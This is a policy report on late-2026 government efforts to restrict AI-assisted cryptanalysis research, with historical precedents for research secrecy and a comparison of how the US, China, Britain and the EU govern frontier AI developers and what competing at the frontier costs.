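The same sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the discussions to the summer, when the three companies began telling officials that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work.

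VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused, and the request may have been narrower than a complete halt. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by a University of Michigan cryptographer, cites a Financial Times report that the NSA wanted further work confined to small teams cooperating with the agency.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies are withholding their methods.

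Anthropic then barred its customers from using Claude to develop new methods of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems that cryptography depends on, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*. The ban applies even to customers whom Anthropic has verified for security work. The company expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but the users affected could include a large share of the world's cryptographers. Anthropic concedes that the filters may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory.

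This ban closely resembles the NSA's second proposal. Neither Anthropic nor the government has said publicly that the NSA required it.

### The NSA's response

The NSA answered on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It was working with AI companies to protect them from foreign spies targeting their technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow their research.

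It is also unclear whether the proposals would be legally binding. According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal rules, which agency would enforce them and how, or how widely they would apply. Democracy Now! reports in *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) that the NSA "directed" the companies to limit their work, but adds that its authority to do so is unclear. Reuters' sources described a request, which is the safer description until someone publishes an order.

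### The arguments over a pause

Sam Altman said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further on 8 December and suggested reserving certain dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

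Most public reaction from specialists has been hostile. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that leading companies and independent experts make three separate arguments that controls would harm national security.

One objection to restricting encryption research is that cryptography becomes trustworthy only by surviving attempts to break it. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in the field, defends such testing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). If researchers stop looking for weaknesses, engineers will not know which systems to replace. Castro (2026) gives an example in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare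 keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the government, found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the plan.

Another argument is that foreigners will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," said Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert. One of Reuters' sources estimated that the pause at Anthropic had set work back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field.

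The third argument concerns the NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. A first look at every discovery would help it with both jobs, and it might prefer to exploit a weakness quietly rather than see it fixed. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, Wheatley (2026) reports Soghoian's remark that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. The suspicion has a basis in the leaks by Edward Snowden, which, as Castro recalls, exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken cryptography, including through a federal standard that NIST later withdrew.

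These arguments are all compatible with delaying the publication of a dangerous result. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) defends delaying disclosure in some cases and notes that Anthropic shared separate findings on post-quantum mathematics privately in November, before the public learned of them. Delaying one result so that engineers can repair the affected systems is ordinary practice in computer security. Requiring a clearance to work on the subject at all would be a much larger step, and the United States has tried it in only one field of science.

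### Atomic research

Physicists began restricting publication of nuclear research before the government did. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions, but a French group led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published its results. By 1940 an American committee was persuading authors to withhold sensitive papers voluntarily. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans must be building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

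The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced voluntary restraint with law. It created the category of Restricted Data, which in the Act's 1954 version covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy. Unlike other classified information, Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government removes it from the category, so lawyers call it "born secret". The rule makes no exception for a private citizen who works out a weapon design without government help.

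The 1946 Act shut out anyone without clearance, including close allies. British scientists had helped build the bomb, but the Act ended most of the cooperation, and Britain had to develop its own weapon, which it tested in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958. If the non-American cryptographers lose access to their own work, as Reuters' source says they may, they could be in a similar position.

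The controls also affected private companies. When KMS Fusion, a Michigan company, wanted to research laser fusion around 1970, it had to negotiate with the Atomic Energy Commission, which eventually let it continue at its own expense under secrecy rules. By then, Congress had opened civilian nuclear power to industry and the government had declassified much of the science of reactors, but the controls on weapon design never ended.

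### The Progressive case

The government tested the born-secret rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced together the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article. The government sued for an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data even if Morland had never seen a secret document.

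Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March 1979. American courts are normally very reluctant to stop the press from publishing, but Warren thought that wrongly allowing this article might contribute to nuclear war, whereas wrongly blocking it would only restrict one magazine's freedom to publish.

During the six months the injunction held, researchers found that a government library had left a report with similar information on its open shelves. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher who had reached much the same conclusions. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine ran the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when the government applies it to a private citizen's own work.

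### The first cryptography conflict, 1977 to 1981

Governments did most of the serious work on cryptography until 1976, when the Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a public line. The following year an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society for engineers that papers at its next conference might break the arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers agreed to defend Hellman but worried about his students, so he presented their papers himself, and nobody prosecuted him.

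In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that US export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they required scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately.

Officials also used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When someone applies for a patent, a defence agency can ask the Patent Office to forbid the applicant from disclosing the invention, even if the applicant developed it without public money. An order lasts up to a year and the government can renew it indefinitely. Violating an order can lead to two years in prison. Inventors may claim compensation for losses an order causes. In 1978 the NSA obtained orders against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and against a group of Seattle inventors who had designed a voice scrambler. After public protests, the government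 withdrew both orders that year. The Act remains in force, and thousands of orders are in effect, mostly on inventions the government paid for.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried to negotiate. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member, dissented. Authors could ignore the agency's advice, and the system did not legally exclude anyone.

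Informal requests not to publish worked best on organisations that had something to lose, such as government business. In the late 1980s Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing new encryption algorithms. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. Someone who had reviewed the paper gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online in 1989. The episode is probably the closest precedent for the present pauses, since a company with federal business followed an informal request that the NSA might have struggled to enforce.

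### Export controls on code

Until 1996 the State Department treated most strong encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence. Americans could still use strong encryption at home, but the rule shut out foreign customers and made it risky to put code on the internet. The government spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread abroad, before closing the case in 1996 without charges. MIT Press could sell PGP's source code abroad as a printed book, but sending the same code on a disk required a licence.

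Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. The district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the main question.

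*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide how far the government may regulate it.

The new rules of January 2000 let companies export most mass-market encryption after a single review and let programmers publish source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits and commercial pressure both contributed to this change. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption while American ones had to sell weakened versions abroad, and online shopping needed security everywhere. Some of the weakened versions remained in old software, where researchers were still finding dangerous flaws in 2015.

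### What NSDD-189 covers

In the early 1980s, officials worried that Soviet scientists were learning too much from American universities. President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it. Otherwise, the government may not restrict the research or its publication, except as other laws provide.

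The directive forces an agency to decide formally whether to classify research. Suppose a mathematician with a federal grant is studying the problems behind encryption. The NSA could try to have her work classified, but it could not leave the work unclassified and informally tell her to keep quiet. Later administrations have reaffirmed the directive, but a president could revoke it without asking Congress.

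NSDD-189 does little for researchers at Anthropic or Google, because it covers federally funded research and the companies fund their own. Its definition also excludes proprietary research that a company would normally keep to itself. The directive protects the mathematician only partly. If Claude refuses to help her because of Anthropic's new terms, the directive does not apply, because a private company has restricted her work. She can continue with pen and paper, but rivals with better tools may overtake her.

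Grubbs expects large technology companies to negotiate access to less restricted models, while start-ups, independent researchers and academics go without. He also thinks some cryptographers would move to Europe or join the AI companies, where they would work in secret. The number of people able to use the best tools on cryptography could then fall sharply, even without a government ban on academic research.

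### Which laws the NSA could use

The Atomic Energy Act has no equivalent for cryptography, so the government would have to find another basis for binding rules:

- **Classification.** Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A company's privately funded theorem would not normally qualify. It might if the company did the work under a government contract or built on classified material from the NSA.
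- **Export controls.** Commerce could send the companies a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, requiring licences before foreign staff see unpublished findings. American citizens and permanent residents could continue the work.
- **Secrecy orders.** These apply to patent applications. Nobody can patent an abstract theorem, and a company can avoid the risk by not filing.
- **A new law.** Congress could make certain code-breaking results secret from their creation. Courts would then probably have to decide the constitutional question that the Progressive case left open.

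None of the existing tools is well suited to imposing a clearance requirement on privately funded mathematics. However, an informal request needs no legal basis, and the companies have the same reasons to agree to one as to join the voluntary model reviews. They may also comply because they agree that the findings are dangerous.

### Why some secrets last longer

The government has kept much of nuclear weapon design secret for 80 years, but it lost control of civilian cryptography in about 25. Three differences help explain this.

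| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption, 1976 to 2000 | AI-assisted mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None beyond an ordinary computer | Frontier models and a lot of computing power to find a result |
| Able outsiders | Few, mostly in state programmes | Academics and companies in many countries | A few frontier developers, and more as other models improve |
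| Checking a result | Hard without experiments or secret data | Easy for a specialist | Often quick, sometimes by computer |

Knowledge is less useful on its own when applying it also requires special materials. A reader of Morland's article still had no plutonium, so the government could lose the court case and keep most of its protection against new hydrogen bombs. Encryption required no such materials, so someone who read a paper on it could write a working program within days.

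AI-assisted mathematics is somewhere between the two. VandeHei's account suggests that breaking encryption might take a great deal of computing power, which governments can track and restrict. But most of that power may go into discovering a method. The method itself could fit in a short document, and a thief who had it would not have to repeat the search. Restricting chips therefore protects a mathematical secret less well than restricting plutonium protects a bomb design.

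The more outside groups are able to find a weakness, the sooner one of them is likely to rediscover it. Suppose each rival group has a 5% chance per month of doing so, independently of the others. With two rivals, the chance that at least one succeeds within six months is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The real odds are unknown, but Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that discovery is not extremely rare for a group with a frontier model. They have not published the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how far apart the discoveries were. If open-weight models keep closing the gap with frontier models, the number of rivals will grow.

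A leak is more valuable when the stolen result is easy to check. A spy who steals part of a bomb design may not know whether it works, but a mathematician can often verify a stolen proof quickly. Every foreign laboratory also knows from the December announcements that there is something to find, which Flyorov had to infer from the absence of published papers.

These conditions favour keeping secrets only briefly. Withholding a particular method while engineers replace the vulnerable systems could do a lot of good, even if a rival finds it a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Officials will have reasons to extend any deadline, because other organisations will take longer and messages that spies have already recorded will remain exposed after the switch.

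The case for requiring clearances across the whole field is much weaker. The requirement would exclude many of the people best able to find and repair weaknesses, and it would have no obvious end date. It might still delay a theft, since fewer people would know each result, but a company can limit access to a finding and still let its uncleared mathematicians look for others.

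## How China, Britain and the European Union channel frontier work

The Chinese government has more say than the US government over which AI services open to the public, who may buy AI companies and whether those companies' researchers may travel. Yet Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models. The British government has little legal power over frontier models and gets early access to some only because developers agree to it. European Union law lets EU officials demand access.

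### Registration and favoured institutions in China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the rule covers ordinary chatbots.

The assessment mainly covers what a model will say. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The official list of risks ranges from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to revealing trade secrets. These tests would not screen out a model that is very good at hacking.

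China's regulator had registered 302 AI services by the end of 2024. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company can train a frontier model and use it internally without registering.

The Chinese government also favours particular companies and laboratories. In 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech technology company iFlytek to lead national AI platforms, and it later added others. Public money also supports institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. But DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, became one of China's leading developers without one of these early designations, so official favour was helpful but not essential.

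### Travel limits on AI staff

China has reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad because it feared that Western companies would poach them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). By late September the restrictions had spread to their families. *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, an article in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, reports that start-up founders, managers and leading researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, as well as their spouses and children, needed approval from Beijing even for short private trips.

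Besides the unpublished practice these reports describe, China has a published rule, in force since 15 September, that lets officials stop people from leaving if they are suspected of breaking export or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the government can easily adjust such vague terms, and that outsiders will learn how it uses them only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

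An engineer in Hangzhou who wants to attend a conference in Vancouver can therefore read the regulation and still not know whether she may go. American deemed-export rules limit what foreigners may learn, whereas the Chinese limits stop citizens from taking what they know abroad. The Chinese limits don't directly reduce the number of people who can do frontier work in China, but they might do so indirectly if Chinese researchers overseas decide not to come home or students avoid companies whose staff need permission to travel.

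### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). It accepted public comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control.

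The prohibited exports include the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Restricted technologies could leave with a licence. The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests:

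- Its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so the controls would not cover the open versions of the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models, though they would still cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

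The ministry's answers to reporters, which 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces, explain what would happen to a restricted model:

| How foreigners would use the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights from a new open release | Automatic licence |
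| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Simplified procedures, such as an automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's servers, under a private deal | Export licence |

These criteria are much more open than the NSA's classified threshold. The ministry also consulted major companies before it published the draft. But exporters have to judge whether the interim registration applies to them, which may be difficult if a model has several uses. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. A general-purpose model might do both, and its developer would have to decide whether an open release qualified for an automatic licence or was illegal.

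The rules on ownership follow a case that embarrassed Beijing. Manus, the maker of a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. As 荣 recounts, Chinese officials prohibited the purchase in April 2026 even though the company had moved, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent.

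### Why China still shares model weights

China can combine tight control with open weights because its registration system governs what the public in China can use. If a company in Brazil runs a Chinese model on its own computers, Chinese censors care little about the answers its customers get.

Publishing a model's weights also gives away less than losing the people who trained it, because they know how they did it and what they plan for the next model. The travel limits and the block on the Manus sale protect this knowledge.

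Releasing open-weight models brings China foreign users. RUSI points out that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei promotes DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Open weights may also suit a country short of advanced chips, since foreign users run the models on their own computers.

This bargain could change. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the best future models at home. For open models, the October draft was close to the lighter end.

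On 22 October, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration appears to have been quick, but officials could now use the procedure to slow or stop a release, even if approval is currently automatic.

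### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then published their findings.

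The institute cannot block a release or fine a developer that refuses to take part, which may be one reason companies give it access. Its testers can ask for a version of a model without safeguards, and the developer doesn't have to worry that the institute will punish it for what they find. But the developer can decide how much to show, and the public cannot insist on seeing the agreement.

Britain's AI Security Institute has published many of its testing tools, including Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Outside researchers can therefore check part of the institute's method, but they would need the developer's permission to repeat a test on an unreleased model.

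### Screening students and investors in Britain

AI companies in Britain can generally hire anyone with the right to work there, and their staff need clearances only for sensitive government work. The state checks some people earlier, through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. It requires many foreign postgraduates and university researchers in sensitive subjects, including AI, to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other partner countries are exempt.

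The scheme mostly selects applicants by nationality and then checks them individually. An Indian doctoral student needs a certificate to study machine learning at a British university, but an American with the same research plan does not. The scheme is less restrictive than the American clearance system because foreigners can pass, but an applicant who fails may lose a university place before any employer could consider her.

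Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company doing specified kinds of AI work must notify the government first, and a deal completed without the required approval is legally void. The rule applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Ministers can block the purchase or impose conditions, such as keeping sensitive work in Britain. This power resembles China's power over Manus, but Britain publishes the categories of business that require notification, and a buyer can challenge a decision in court.

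### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most closely if they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. This published threshold is a tenth of the figure in China's draft. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would exceed the EU's threshold but fall below China's computing threshold, and its status in the United States would depend on a secret test of its hacking ability.

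Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer, but it must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to establish whether the developer is following the law if the documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

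These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Office does not appear to have published any completed evaluation under Article 92, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but does not define the term. The British institute, by contrast, has access but no power to act on what it finds.

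The EU does not require approval before a model is released, but it has stricter formal rules than America or China for open models, which cannot be recalled after release. The AI Act spares many open models some paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk. American officials exempt open-weight models from review, and China would license new open releases automatically.

### The four systems side by side

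| | United States | China | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may work? | Companies choose, subject to export law; classified work needs clearances | Companies choose, but leading staff reportedly need permission to travel | Companies choose; many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects need a certificate | Companies choose, under each country's immigration and security rules |
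| Who sees models first? | Security agencies and the Commerce Department's testing centre, by agreement | The internet regulator, for public services in China | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | No routine review; the AI Office can demand information and access |
| Who is favoured? | Cleared contractors, trusted partners and national laboratories | State laboratories and chosen companies | Winners of "sovereign AI" funding | Users of publicly funded computing centres |
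| Are the criteria public? | The main threshold and framework are not | Service standards and draft export thresholds are; travel lists are not | Investment and student rules are; testing agreements mostly are not | Yes, though the required depth of access is unclear |

### How allies responded to losing access

On 2 June, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic announced it was widening access to Mythos, partly to repair relations with European organisations. Ten days later, Lutnick's order led the company to switch off its two newest models for everyone. RUSI concluded that allies had seen that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight if the US government wished.

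European leaders' immediate response was weak. They met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian but did not discuss the order, according to RUSI, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. France and Germany could complain to the White House but could not restore the service themselves.

The longer-term response was to spend more on alternatives, although much of this had begun earlier. The European Commission had just announced a technological sovereignty package that included a plan for open-source tools and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the government's plan at £1.1 billion. In September, technology executives called for £20 billion in an open letter, warning that Britain risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for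 £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*).

These projects predate the cut-off, which strengthened the argument for them. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, and Southeast Asia, India and the Gulf states had their own models. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push more countries towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones. A government that adopts an open-weight model can keep running it without Washington's permission, but it may still depend on a Chinese company for its next model.

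### Whether national projects let more people in

Britain's most ambitious project is Lumen Sovereign, which the start-up Cosine describes as the country's first sovereign frontier model. Cosine announced it on 8 June, four days before the American order. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists eleven organisations that have signed memorandums of understanding to help shape it, including BT, HSBC, BAE Systems, Babcock and PwC. Others are Thales UK, Leonardo UK and Telefónica Tech, whose parent companies are French, Italian and Spanish, so "sovereign" does not mean that every participant is British-owned.

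If Cosine succeeds, Britain will have another AI developer, and the banks and defence contractors in the group will have an alternative to American suppliers. But those companies are already among the best connected in the country. A small hospital software firm gains little unless it can buy access on similar terms, and it has no comparable say in what the model is built to do.

Cosine plans to train Lumen on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and the training run achieves 40% of that speed, the whole machine would need about 53 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations and almost 18 months to reach the 10²⁶ in China's draft. Cosine could save most of that time by adapting an existing open-weight model, but Lumen would then depend on the work of another developer, quite possibly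 a foreign one.

The British government is also choosing companies to support directly. On 2 December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced Doubleword and Arondite as the first two winners of a £180 million procurement scheme. Companies in the scheme keep their intellectual property, according to Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026). This helps start-ups because they can sell what they develop to other customers. The government scheduled a second round for 7 December.

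Security agencies have a growing role in this funding. In November the government's Sovereign AI Fund invested in the defence company Agon alongside the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, 2026). A single investment does not amount to a list of approved companies, but if later investors and government buyers treat such backing as a sign of trustworthiness, firms without it will find it harder to compete.

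So far the British projects have added organisations more than they have widened the group that makes decisions. The trade-off is clearest in the use of public computing time. If Cosine used all of Isambard-AI for 53 days, university researchers could not use it then. Releasing Lumen's weights would give those researchers something in return and let companies outside the group of eleven build on the model without asking to join.

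## How far security rules narrow the field beyond what cost already does

Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 advanced chips, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Very few organisations could close a gap that large even without security rules, so a small number of developers is not in itself evidence that security policy has narrowed the field.

### What it costs to compete

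In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. But a developer also pays for experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final training runs for its released models.

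Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, 2026). It has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030.

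Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
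| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use.

A sixth developer could in principle rent chips too. Most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026), and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The obstacle is cost, since building and equipping a one-gigawatt AI data centre takes about $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

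Staying slightly behind the frontier costs much less than leading it. Denain and Wu found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on computing for research over roughly a year, each less than 5% of OpenAI's 2024 figure. Z.ai's figure excludes machines it owns. Followers can learn from the leaders which ideas work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Cost therefore explains why so few companies are at the frontier better than it explains which companies are just behind it, so security rules can make more difference among the followers.

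Cost and security are also hard to separate completely. An older Epoch AI study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, attributed 29–49% of the cost of developing a model to research staff. If a clearance rule halved the number of people a company could hire, salaries would probably rise, and the rule's effect would appear in the accounts as a higher cost of AI research.

### The number of developers before and after the 2026 measures

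All five American developers in the table were still active in December 2026, when their companies agreed safety deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force. By this count, the year's security measures did not reduce the number of organisations at the American frontier, though the table covers only the leading developers Epoch AI selected.

Anthropic is the most useful case because the government acted against it twice, through the Pentagon's designation and the June export order. Even so, its annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. A start-up with one product might not have survived the same treatment.

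Six months is also too short to see the full effect, because a new developer would need years to raise money, hire researchers and secure chips. If investors decided in July 2026 not to back a company because its founders were foreign, that decision would not show up in any count of existing developers.

### What RAND learned from other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, is the best survey of how security rules affect companies. It compares US compliance regimes for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards and several kinds of government contracting. It counts seven regimes but lists eight. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though relatively few of them worked at AI companies at the time.

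Small firms struggled under several of these regimes. Many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, said in earlier surveys and reviews that the rules for classified information and defence cybersecurity were significant barriers to federal work. They often had no security team and had to pay for upgrades, assessments and training on top of the initial expense, and some gave up defence work. Smaller health care providers had trouble completing the risk assessments that the law required.

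The Pentagon used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, which was cheaper than an outside assessment but worked badly. Auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls, and some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment, which improves security but is harder on small companies.

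This evidence makes it plausible that strict rules would keep some small AI developers out. It does not show how many, because it comes mostly from firms' accounts of their own difficulties. RAND did not compare the number of companies in regulated industries with the number in similar unregulated ones. It also had too little data to establish which regimes produced the best security.

RAND does not recommend a single regime for AI. It offers four options and says the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers think the models are:

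- **Legally required standards.** A regulator in the Commerce Department would inspect high-risk developers and could suspend their training runs. RAND expects this to give the most security and impose the greatest burden.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Only developers that wanted government business would have to comply.
- **Industry certification.** Developers would set shared standards through a consortium and publish the names of members that broke them.
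- **Voluntary cooperation.** The government would help with intelligence, security testing and staff vetting, without imposing standards.

### What compliance costs

In 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported that agencies and cloud companies gave costs for a FedRAMP security authorisation ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

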